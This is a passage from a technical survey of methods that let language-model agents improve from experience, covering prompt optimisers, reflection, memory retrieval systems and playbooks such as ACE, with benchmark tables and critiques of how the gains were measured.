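The agent with GEPA's prompts didn't retrieve manual passages while it worked. But during the prompt search, the feedback function had used error messages to find relevant passages, so GEPA could copy hardware knowledge into the prompts. GEPA also ran the ten-step agent many times with different prompts, so part of the improvement over plain refinement may come from extra attempts. The single prompt recovered most of the gain, which suggests that much of what GEPA learned applied to several kernels. However, GEPA had trained on these kernels, so the result isn't evidence about new ones.

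In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote CUDA kernels, which run on Nvidia chips, for 35 tasks. At first, almost none ran faster than the standard PyTorch version, but GEPA raised the share that did to over 20%. Agrawal and colleagues call both sets of results early.

### EvoTest: replaying the same game

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reflection, memory and prompt optimisation by having agents replay text adventure games. An agent played one game for 50 episodes of up to 110 steps, starting from the same position each time. The score was the average over all episodes as a share of the maximum, so agents that learned faster scored higher.

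In EvoTest, their own method, a second model reads the transcript after each episode and proposes new versions of the prompt, the agent's settings and the code that consults its memory. The memory records actions that earned points and sequences that made no progress. EvoTest chooses the version for the next episode with a rule like the one ProTeGi uses to test prompts, so it can return to the old version if a new one does badly.

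The table gives scores in percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing.

| Method | Detective | Library | Mean of the other four games | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21 | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Past transcripts in the context | 25 | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| Retrieved parts of past transcripts | 32 | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Running summary | 45 | 33 | 18 | 25 |
| Reflexion | 58 | 41 | 23 | 32 |
| TextGrad | 61 | 45 | 20 | 31 |
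| EvoPrompt, an evolutionary prompt optimiser | 65 | 48 | 23 | 34 |
| EvoTest | 94 | 77 | 28 | 47 |

Reflexion and the prompt optimisers did about equally well, and much better than retrieval. However, the retrieval agent stored raw transcripts instead of written lessons. Its store also covered only one game, so the experiment didn't test whether retrieval can pick out relevant experience from a mixture of tasks.

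Most of EvoTest's lead came from two games. On Detective, removing the prompt rewriting lowered its score from 94 to 52, while removing the memory lowered it only to 82. When He and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions to the second model with a general request to improve the prompt, the score fell to 65, the same as EvoPrompt's.

An agent that replays one game can improve by writing itself a walkthrough. The EvoTest paper acknowledges that its strategies are a form of "strategic overfitting" and might fail if, for example, a key were in a different room.

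### Learning to write reflections for other tasks

A reflection meant for new tasks has to leave out details specific to one task, such as the location of a lamp. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to write such reflections. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the actor, attempts three or five tasks once each. Another copy, the reflector, reads the trajectories and writes a new system prompt. The actor then uses this prompt on different tasks of the same type, and the cycle repeats ten times.

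The researchers trained only the reflector. For each batch of trajectories, it wrote several candidate prompts, and the actor replayed the same batch with each one. The researchers then used GRPO to train the reflector on the actor's scores. Training scores came from retries, but the test used kinds of task that the reflector hadn't seen in training. The table gives success rates in percent with batches of five. The first two rows are from ALFWorld, and the others from MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds.

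| New type of task | Initial prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 13.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Find and place two objects | 27.7 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Zap a wand | 10.4 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

With batches of three, the trained reflector did better on every task type except the wand task. For the cooling tasks, it generated advice for the actor to consider places such as the fridge, which is useful in any kitchen. The untrained reflector also improved on the initial prompt in most cases, so the model already had some ability to draw lessons for similar tasks.

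These scores overstate the gain over the initial prompt. Shalev and colleagues scored each of the ten prompts on a fixed set of tasks and reported the best result on that same set, so the best score was partly due to luck. The comparison between the two reflectors is fairer because each reflector's score is the best of ten.

The results show that practice on retries can teach a model to write lessons that help with new tasks of a similar kind. Transfer to a very different environment was less reliable. On ALFWorld, a reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five beat the untrained one on four of six task types, but one trained with batches of three did worse on all six. Chen and colleagues also found modest transfer when they tested agents on separate tasks after a stream of changing ones. The three methods gained an average of 1.4 to 3.7 points by the end.

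## One pass through a stream: storing and retrieving past experience

When an agent meets each task only once, what it learns from one task has to help with others. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, state this problem formally. Tasks q(1) to q(T) arrive one at a time, and M(t) is the memory store when task t arrives. Each task then involves four operations:

C(t) = R(q(t), M(t))

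y(t) = Agent(q(t), C(t))

r(t) = Eval(q(t), y(t))

M(t+1) = Update(M(t), E(q(t), y(t), r(t)))

R retrieves the items C(t) that look relevant to the task. The agent reads them and produces a trajectory y(t), which Eval gives a score r(t). E extracts lessons from the task, the trajectory and the score, and Update puts them in the store. The aim is to choose R and E to maximise the total score, r(1) + … + r(T). A lesson from task t can't help before task t + 1, so a lesson can help with more tasks if the agent learns it early.

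### What an agent can store

Synapse stores raw trajectories. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the most similar ones and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns successful runs into routines, with placeholders for the details of the original task.

According to *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ExpeL collects trajectories and turns them into insights and rules in ordinary language. It can derive these by comparing several attempts, such as a failure and a success at the same task. A-Mem writes structured notes, links related ones and revises old ones as new ones arrive. Wu and colleagues class A-Mem as conversational memory, which mostly records what a user has said rather than how to solve a problem.

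In the table-booking episode from earlier, the agent entered a party of two without asking, and the user was bringing four friends. These made-up entries show what each method might store:

| Form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory (Synapse) | The request, every page the agent opened, the booking call with a party of two, and the confirmation |
| Routine (AWM) | To book a table, open the page for {restaurant}, enter {date}, {time} and {party size}, and submit the form |
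| Insight (ExpeL) | The attempt that guessed the party size failed and the one that asked succeeded, so ask for any required detail the user has left out |
| Linked note (A-Mem) | Friday dinner at an Italian restaurant for five people, with links to notes about the user's friends and earlier bookings |

Synapse and AWM normally store only successful runs, so they would store the failed booking only if a judge mistook the confirmation for proof of success. Synapse's raw trajectory would then probably do more harm than AWM's routine, because a later agent could copy the guess. The routine at least shows that the form needs a party size, though it has no step for asking for it. The A-Mem note would help if the same group went out again, but not with another customer's booking.

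### Building routines from successful runs

AWM prompts a model to look through a successful run for routines that other tasks are likely to share. For example, it might keep only the product search from a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. Each routine has a short description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Later routines can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps to begin a routine for finding a place's zip code.

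When tasks arrive in a stream, AWM has a model judge each attempt and writes routines only from those judged successful. It keeps a separate collection of routines for each website and gives the agent the whole collection, so it doesn't need to search for similar items. The playbook methods Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE similarly give the agent one growing text to read.

Wang and colleagues tested AWM with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. The agent solved 35.5% of the tasks and took an average of 5.9 steps per task. An agent that read pages in the same format but had no memory solved 15.0% and took 7.9 steps. An agent that used 14 workflows written by experts solved 33.0%.

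The researchers also tried turning each routine into a single command that the agent could call. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the agent used these commands in only 18.5% of tasks. The commands could also fail when a page changed partway through. For example, a flight-booking website may show a list of airports when the agent enters "New York", and a fixed sequence of clicks can't choose from the list.

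### How ReasoningBank works

AWM discards failures, although a failure can contain the more useful lesson, as in the booking example. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, designed their memory system to learn from both outcomes. It handles each task as follows:

1. The system computes an embedding of the new request and finds the most similar past request.
2. It adds the lessons from that past task to the agent's system prompt. The prompt tells the agent to discuss at each step whether it wants to use each lesson.
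3. The agent attempts the task.
4. The same model judges the attempt. For a web task, it reads the request, the trajectory, the final state of the page and the agent's answer, then labels the attempt a success or a failure. It doesn't see the known answer.
5. Another call to the model writes up to three lessons. After a success, the model explains why the attempt worked. After a failure, it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
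6. The system appends the lessons to the store. It doesn't merge or delete anything.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The instructions tell the model to leave out website names and other details specific to the request. For the failed booking, the title might be "Confirm missing details before submitting", and the explanation might tell the agent to compare the form's required fields with the user's request.

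In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase from an online shop. The agent without memory looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With ReasoningBank, the agent retrieved a lesson about checking the full purchase history and found the right date. In another example, the agent had to buy the cheapest of the best-rated men's shoes. It took 29 steps without memory, mostly because it couldn't find the right category filter, and 10 steps with a lesson about filtering.

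### Results on web and programming tasks

Ouyang and colleagues ran 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map website because of technical problems. They gave Synapse and AWM the same procedures for retrieving and adding items as ReasoningBank, so that the methods differed only in what they stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the average number of steps in brackets. In the last column, the agent attempted each task five times in parallel.

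| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 (9.7) | 42.1 (9.2) | 44.1 (9.0) | 48.8 (8.3) | 51.8 (7.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 (8.8) | 47.7 (8.5) | 47.6 (8.7) | 53.9 (7.4) | 56.3 (7.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 (8.0) | 42.6 (7.9) | 40.8 (8.9) | 46.3 (7.3) | 48.8 (7.2) |

With these older models, ReasoningBank scored 4.6 to 8.3 points higher than the agent without memory, and it beat both other memory methods every time. Ouyang and colleagues also report a large gain on tasks that involve several websites, which they take as evidence that the lessons transfer. But there were only 29 of these tasks. ReasoningBank solved four with each Gemini model, compared with three and two for the agents without memory. With Claude, it solved one, and the agent without memory solved none.

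SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software bugs, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the share of bugs fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% and cut the average number of steps from 30.3 to 27.5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the share from 54.0% to 57.4% and cut the steps from 21.1 to 19.8. Synapse fixed 35.4% of the bugs with Flash and 53.4% with Pro. The researchers left out AWM because the agent could type any command, which made common routines hard to extract.

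On Mind2Web, the agent has to predict each action in a recorded web task. The test was designed for agents that learn from a separate training set, and its three parts cover new tasks on websites from that set, new websites, and new subject areas. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps from 40.3% to 44.9% on new tasks, from 31.7% to 33.9% on new websites, and from 31.9% to 36.6% in new subject areas. Agents using ReasoningBank rarely got every step of a task right; the highest rate was 5.1%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on new tasks.

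Ouyang and colleagues take the gain on new subject areas as evidence of generalisation. But ReasoningBank starts with an empty store and learns from the test tasks as they arrive, so by the middle of the stream it may already have lessons from the same subject area as the current task. Wang and colleagues noted that AWM can likewise avoid the gap between training and test tasks because it learns from the test stream.

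### What contributes to the gain

Ouyang and colleagues ran most of their further tests on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ReasoningBank solved 49.7% of them, compared with 39.0% without memory. When it learned only from successes, it solved 46.5%, so learning from failures as well helped it solve about six more tasks. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because the agent treats a routine taken from a failed run as an example to follow.

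Retrieving lessons from more past tasks lowered the success rate, from 49.7% with one task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. The extra lessons came from less similar tasks and may have distracted the agent or conflicted with each other.

ReasoningBank used about 53,100 tokens per task, 4.3% more than the agent without memory. Judging attempts and writing lessons took about 3,700 tokens, but the agent partly offset this by finishing in fewer steps. Synapse used 58,500 tokens and AWM used 59,400.

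### When the model misjudges its own attempt

ReasoningBank can learn the wrong lesson if the model labels a failure as a success. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 72.7% of its attempts as successes or failures. To measure the effect of these errors, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the model's labels with the true outcomes, then reversed some of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were. In *ReasoningBank*, a Google blog post, Yan and Lee (2026) conclude that the system is quite robust to such errors.

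This is plausible, because the label mainly determines which instructions the model gets when it writes the lessons. The model still reads the whole trajectory, so it can notice a mistake in a supposed success. But random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones, and reversing labels at random doesn't test consistent errors. If the booking confirmation misled the model every time the agent guessed a party size, the store would fill up with lessons in favour of guessing, with few correct lessons to counter them.

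### Learning from several attempts at once

A single trajectory may not show which of the agent's choices mattered. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had the agent attempt each task several times in parallel, using the same retrieved lessons. A model reads the trajectories together, looks for strategies that led to success and mistakes that led to failure, and writes up to five lessons for the whole group. For example, if the agent asked for the party size in three of five booking attempts and guessed it in the other two, the model could compare the two approaches.

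More attempts can raise the score because one happens to succeed or because they lead to better lessons. To isolate the second effect, the researchers scored one randomly chosen attempt out of the five. By this measure, success on the shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Synapse gained only 0.6 points from the same procedure, and AWM gained 1.1.

ReasoningBank reached 55.1% when a model chose the best of the five attempts. It reached 52.4% when it wrote lessons from each attempt separately, so comparing the attempts helped it solve about five more tasks. Without any memory, choosing the best of five raised the score only from 39.0% to 42.2%. Another version, in which the agent rechecked and revised one attempt several times, reached 54.5%. These gains take much more computation, because the agent has to attempt every task five times instead of once.

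### Learning which items help

ReasoningBank doesn't record whether a lesson helped, so it can retrieve the same useless lesson many times. Some systems estimate how much reward each item is likely to bring and use this estimate, alone or with similarity, to choose what to retrieve.

Memento, an agent that answers research questions by searching the web and using other tools, stores past tasks as cases. Each case contains the task, the agent's plan and whether it succeeded. In the basic version, the agent retrieves the cases with the most similar tasks. In the learned version, a small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it reads case c. The agent then reads the cases with the highest estimates. After each task, Zhou and colleagues train this network to reduce the loss

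L = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network estimated 0.8 and the agent succeeded, the loss is 0.22. If the agent failed, the loss is 1.61, which leads to a larger correction. The language model's weights stay fixed, although the small network's weights change.

Case memory improved Memento's results by 4.7 to 9.6 points on kinds of question it had not learned from. The complete system scored 87.9% on the public part of GAIA, a test whose questions require tools, but a question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. That score also depends heavily on the models and search tools, so the comparison with and without case memory is better evidence of how much retrieval helps.

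Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use a simpler method with no extra network. Each memory item has a number, Q, that starts at 0. Whenever the agent uses an item, the system updates this number:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α (r − Q(old))

Here r is the reward for the task and α, which they set to 0.3, controls how quickly Q changes. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1. The agent retrieves a new lesson about asking for the party size, and the booking succeeds. The lesson's Q becomes 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. After a second success, it becomes 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51. If the third booking fails, Q drops to 0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.51) = 0.057, so one failure nearly cancels two successes.

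With a fixed mix of tasks, the average value of Q converges to the item's expected reward, but Q keeps fluctuating because the latest result always counts for 30%. For an item that succeeds half the time, the variance formula in the *MemRL* paper gives Q a standard deviation of about 0.42 around its true value of 0. A smaller α would make the estimate steadier but slower to change.

MemRL retrieves items in two stages. It first discards items whose similarity to the new request is below a threshold. It then ranks the most similar remaining items by

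score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

after putting similarity and Q on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. In this made-up example, three items have passed the threshold for a new restaurant booking:

| Item | Record | Similarity | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: enter two if the user gives no number | One failure | 0.96 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
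| B: ask how many people are coming | Two successes | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| C: check all required fields, then ask about any gaps | New | 0.90 | 0 | −0.46 |

Similarity alone would put A first. MemRL puts B first because B has a better record, which is the kind of correction learned retrieval is meant to make. But C comes last, even though it's as similar as B and covers more cases, because the agent has never used it and so it has no record. If the agent keeps choosing other items, C will never get one.

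### Results for MemRL

Zhang and colleagues gave the agent ten passes through each set of tasks, so many of their results measure repeated attempts. In a test closer to a stream, they froze the store after training and used it on new tasks in programming, operating systems, databases and simulated household chores. The average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with ordinary retrieval by similarity and 79.4% with MemRL. Most of the gain therefore came from having relevant experience, and MemRL's better choice of items added about three points.

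In a test on operating-system tasks, results were best when similarity and Q had equal weight in the score. Retrieval by similarity alone stopped improving early, and retrieval that gave all the weight to Q was unstable.

The largest gain over repeated passes came on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose from 35.7% without memory to 57.0% in the tenth pass. The questions have little in common, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent memorising solutions to questions it had already seen. An agent that used only feedback from earlier attempts at the same question did just as well, solving 61.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 60.6% for MemRL.

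They also gave Gemini's store to Qwen3-235B, which raised Qwen3's accuracy on the exam from 15.0% to 53.1%. The store came from the same questions, so the gain may simply reflect access to Gemini's solutions rather than the transfer of general problem-solving patterns they describe.

### Giving new items a chance

Wu and colleagues identify a second weakness in MemRL's values. An item that the agent uses on easy tasks will get a high Q even if it makes no difference, while a useful item may get a low Q if the agent uses it on hard ones. This could explain part of the close relation that Zhang and colleagues found between Q and success, with success rates rising from 21.5% for the lowest Q values to 88.1% for the highest.

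Wu and colleagues' system, U-Mem, addresses both problems. It attempts each task with and without memory and uses the difference between the two scores as the reward, so the reward is zero if the agent succeeds both times. The comparison gives a fairer estimate of a memory's value but requires a second attempt.

U-Mem stores a mean and a variance for each item instead of a single value. The variance is high when the system has little evidence about the item. To choose items, the system draws a random value from each one's distribution, a technique known as Thompson sampling, and combines that value with similarity. A new item has a wide distribution, so its random value will sometimes be high enough for it to be chosen. Its starting mean comes from the ten most similar items already in the store, so a new lesson about restaurant bookings would start with a mean close to those of existing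 lessons on the subject.

When the agent fails, U-Mem also requests a correct solution, first from a stronger model, then from that model with a code interpreter, and finally from an expert. Gemini 3 Pro served as the expert in the experiments. The agent's model compares the correct solution with its failed attempt and writes lessons about the difference.

Wu and colleagues let the agent learn from a stream of training tasks, then froze the store and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the memory methods. The HotpotQA test has 500 questions, but AIME 2025 has only 30.

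| Method | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 7B | AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 37.8 | 62.4 | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.4 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 52.0 |
| MemRL | 47.8 | 70.4 | 7.3 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 46.6 | – | 13.3 | – |
| U-Mem | 52.4 | 71.6 | 13.3 | 54.0 |

U-Mem's lead over the other memory systems comes partly from learning from stronger models, which the others didn't do. To isolate the effect of retrieval, Wu and colleagues changed only U-Mem's retrieval method and tested it on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5 7B. It scored 47.8% with similarity alone, 50.4% with MemRL's method and 52.4% with Thompson sampling. Learned values therefore added 2.6 points and switching to Thompson sampling another 2.0, while memory as a whole added 14.6.

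U-Mem scored 49.4% when it learned only from the first stronger model. The full system, which consulted the simulated expert on 23% of cases, scored 52.4%. U-Mem also merges similar items and deletes duplicates, and without this step it scored 49.2%. However, repeated rewriting can damage a memory store.

The gains were smaller on tasks with no single right answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, U-Mem raised a model judge's score from 45.1% to 49.3% on following complex instructions, and from 56.2% to 58.7% on technical questions. ReasoningBank made no clear difference on either.

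### What a rising score shows

Researchers often plot the share of tasks solved so far, but this can rise without any learning if later tasks are easier. For example, an agent that learns nothing might solve 30% of the first 50 tasks and 60% of the next 50, which would raise its running average from 30% to 45%. Running an agent without memory on the same tasks in the same order controls for task difficulty. Wang and colleagues did this for the map tasks in WebArena, where AWM's lead grew to as much as 22.5 points after a few dozen tasks. That growing lead is much better evidence of learning than a rising curve alone.

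The order can also change how much the agent learns. In a stream with 30 other bookings, the lesson from a failed booking can help with all of them if the failure comes first, but with none if it comes last. Learning from an easy task may make a harder one solvable, as when AWM built the zip-code routine on an earlier routine. A fair estimate needs several runs with the tasks in different orders. ReasoningBank's main tables give one score for each setting, with no range across orders, so they don't show how much of a method's lead depends on the order.

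Near-duplicate tasks can make memory look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in details such as names, so an agent that has solved one may be able to solve the others by repeating the same steps. Wang and colleagues checked this with a smaller set containing one task from each template. AWM solved 33.2% of these tasks and the agent without memory solved 20.5%, a lead of 12.7 points, compared with 20.5 points on the full set. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that near-duplicates accounted for a substantial part of the gain and that much of it remained without them.

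Memory also tends to help more when the tasks are similar. Across Wu and colleagues' four benchmarks, U-Mem's gain correlated at 0.89 with the average similarity between each test task and its nearest training task. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule, but Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency, except on Humanity's Last Exam.

Using a single benchmark makes retrieval easier too. AWM's tests separated the tasks by website, so every routine the agent read came from the right website. On SWE-bench Verified, every stored lesson is about fixing software. An agent that both books restaurant tables and edits spreadsheets has more chances to retrieve something irrelevant, and that risk matters more when the mix of tasks changes.

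A single pass doesn't retest earlier tasks, so it can also fail to detect forgetting. ReasoningBank never deletes a lesson, but by default it retrieves lessons from only one past task. If a newer task's request is slightly closer in wording to the current one, its lessons will replace the older ones in the prompt, even if the older ones were better.

MemRL's repeated passes through Humanity's Last Exam give some evidence about forgetting. For each pass, Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of the agent's failures were on questions it had solved before. This share averaged 4.1% for MemRL and 5.1% for MemP, a memory system without learned values. It rose to 7.3% when they removed MemRL's similarity threshold and the common scale for its scores. Some of these failures may not be forgetting, because an agent could solve a question by luck in one pass and fail it in the next with the same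 memory.

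## Playbooks: a prompt that accumulates entries like a memory

A memory system can store the right lesson and still fail to retrieve it. Playbook methods avoid this by putting all their lessons in the prompt every time, which means the agent also reads the useless and wrong ones.

### Dynamic Cheatsheet

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) presented an early playbook method. In the basic version, a model reads a question and the current cheatsheet, then answers. A second call, the curator, reads the question, the answer and the old cheatsheet, and writes a complete new one. The curator doesn't see the right answer, so it has to judge what is worth keeping. In another version, the system first retrieves the three most similar past questions with the model's answers, and the curator uses them to update the cheatsheet before the model answers the new question.

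The most striking result was on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99% with the retrieval version. Early in the stream, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, and the program stayed in the cheatsheet for later puzzles. With similar instructions but a cheatsheet that always stayed empty, it solved only 19%, so most of the gain came from the stored program. The game is an almost ideal case for a cheatsheet because one program solves every puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

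Smaller models gained less. They produced few correct solutions, so their cheatsheets filled up with flawed ones.

### How ACE edits a playbook

ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, keeps the growing text but changes how the system edits it. Zhang and colleagues divide the work into three roles, which can all use the same model:

1. The generator attempts the task with the current playbook and notes which entries were useful or misleading.
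2. The reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, then draws lessons from them. It can revise these lessons several times.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or changed entries.

Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook without another model call. Each entry has an identifier, a short text and two counters, which record how often the system has marked it helpful or harmful. The code also compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the playbook gets too long.

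Here is a made-up part of a playbook after the failed restaurant booking:

| Entry | Text | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Check that the restaurant is open on the requested day. | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | If the user hasn't given the party size, ask before booking. | 0 | 0 |

Entry 15 is the only text the curator had to write. If the booking tool later starts requiring a phone number, the curator can add an entry about it without changing the other two. The agent will read all three entries on every task, even one unrelated to booking, such as converting a spreadsheet.

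ACE can run on a stream or on a fixed training set, which it goes through up to five times.

### Context collapse

A curator that rewrites the whole text loses any old lesson it doesn't copy into the new version. Zhang and colleagues call an extreme case of this "context collapse". They found it when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out tasks across simulated apps. After 60 steps, the cheatsheet had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no cheatsheet.

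One case doesn't show how often collapse happens, but a second experiment supports making small edits. It compared the full version of ACE with one that lacked incremental updates. On AppWorld's normal test set, the full version completed 76.2% of tasks, the version without incremental updates completed 67.3%, and the agent without a playbook completed 63.7%. Most of ACE's gain therefore depended on editing entries separately.

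### Results on training sets and streams

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles. Besides AppWorld, they tested ACE on FiNER, in which the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and Formula, which requires financial calculations. For AppWorld, they reported the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant of a task, each on a normal and a harder test set. The AppWorld column averages these four scores. All figures are percentages.

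| Method | Known answers | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, training set | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, training set | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, training set | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, stream | Yes | – | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, stream | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, stream | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
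| ACE, stream | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

ACE beat GEPA by 13 points on AppWorld. ACE's stream result of 59.5% needs correcting because it started with a playbook already built from the training tasks. Without one, it scored 56.1%. If Dynamic Cheatsheet also started empty, as it normally does, ACE's lead on the stream was about 4 points instead of 8.

Known answers made little difference on AppWorld, where failing code produces an error message the reflector can use, but a wrong label in a financial document produces no such message. On the FiNER stream without known answers, ACE scored 3.4 points below the unadapted model and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 2.4 points below it. Dynamic Cheatsheet also lost 5.0 points on Formula. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, Dynamic Cheatsheet lost 10.8 points on FiNER but ACE gained 3.9, so weak feedback doesn't always do harm.

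Occasional bad lessons did little damage in a test on FiNER. When the researchers told the reflector to write harmful lessons at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% normally. Harmful lessons at every step lowered it to 66.7%, 4 points below the unadapted model. This test is weaker evidence about a reflector that is usually reasonable but makes the same mistake repeatedly.

ACE's advantage over GEPA was smaller with other models. On AppWorld, after training with known answers, it was 2.8 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4.0 with GPT-5.1, although the GPT-5.1 figure covers only the normal test set. The advantage also varied by task. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised accuracy on medical diagnosis from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%. On turning questions into database queries, ACE scored 52.9% and GEPA 52.2%, but GEPA did better on the harder queries.

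Zhang and colleagues argue that prompt optimisers such as GEPA favour short, general prompts and leave out details that agents need. But the GEPA prompt they print for AppWorld is detailed. It includes an instruction to put files created in March in a folder for Rome and files from April in one for Santorini, which looks like a leftover from a single training task. Keeping the wrong details may have been part of GEPA's problem in this test.

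### What a playbook costs

Building ACE's playbook for AppWorld took about 2.6 hours and 357 rollouts, compared with 15 hours and 1,434 rollouts for GEPA. Another table in the same paper gives ACE 2,075 rollouts and GEPA 1,455, but it seems to count each of ACE's model calls as a rollout. Token counts are easier to compare. ACE read 39 million tokens and GEPA read 204 million. In that run, ACE went through the training tasks once, with one round of reflection. ACE's best accuracy came from a configuration that made several passes and used more compute.

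GEPA used about two thirds of its input tokens to score candidate prompts on validation tasks. ACE skips this step and adds its entries without checking whether they raise the score.

On the FiNER stream, ACE took 1.5 hours and cost $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70. Dynamic Cheatsheet must regenerate its whole text after every question.

Compared with GEPA's prompt, ACE's playbook does worse on the cost of using it than on the cost of building it. On AppWorld, the agent read about 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE's playbook and 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount cut the input cost of ACE's playbook by 82.6%. GEPA's prompt also repeats from call to call, so the same discount would make it cheaper too.

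### A controlled comparison

The original studies of ACE and GEPA used different models and mostly different tasks, but Vassilyev and colleagues compared the two methods under the same conditions in *Reflective Context Learning*. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Nano, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the reflections and edits. BrowseComp+ asks the agent hard research questions that it answers by searching, and RewardBench2 asks a model to rank responses. The last column shows ACE with six additions, and the scores are percentages.

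| Test and agent model | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE | ACE with all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld Normal, Flash Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld Normal, Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| AppWorld Challenge, Flash Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| AppWorld Challenge, Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+, Flash Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp+, Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
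| RewardBench2, Flash Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench2, Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 |

ACE's clearest advantage was again on AppWorld. With Nano, GEPA lost 5.3 points on the normal set and 9.1 on the harder one, while ACE gained about 5 on each. On BrowseComp+, the two methods differed by only two or three questions out of 150. On RewardBench2, ACE lowered Nano's score by 4.5 points and GEPA raised it by 9.3. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that step-by-step rules suit an agent carrying out a procedure but can interfere with a single judgement.

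The additions come mostly from ordinary machine learning. The third column of the next table shows in how many of the eight settings each addition improved on plain ACE. The last column shows how often removing it from the full version lowered the score.

| Addition | How it works | Helped when added | Hurt when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Uses up to three failures for each edit instead of one | 6 | 7 |
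| Grouped attempts | Runs each task three times, so the reflector can compare a success with a failure | 7 | 7 |
| Failure replay | Returns to tasks the agent failed earlier | 6 | 6 |
| Record of past edits | Tracks what changed and why, so that later edits don't undo useful ones | 5 | 7 |
| Structured reflection | Asks separately for the type of failure, its cause and what the playbook lacks | 7 | 6 |
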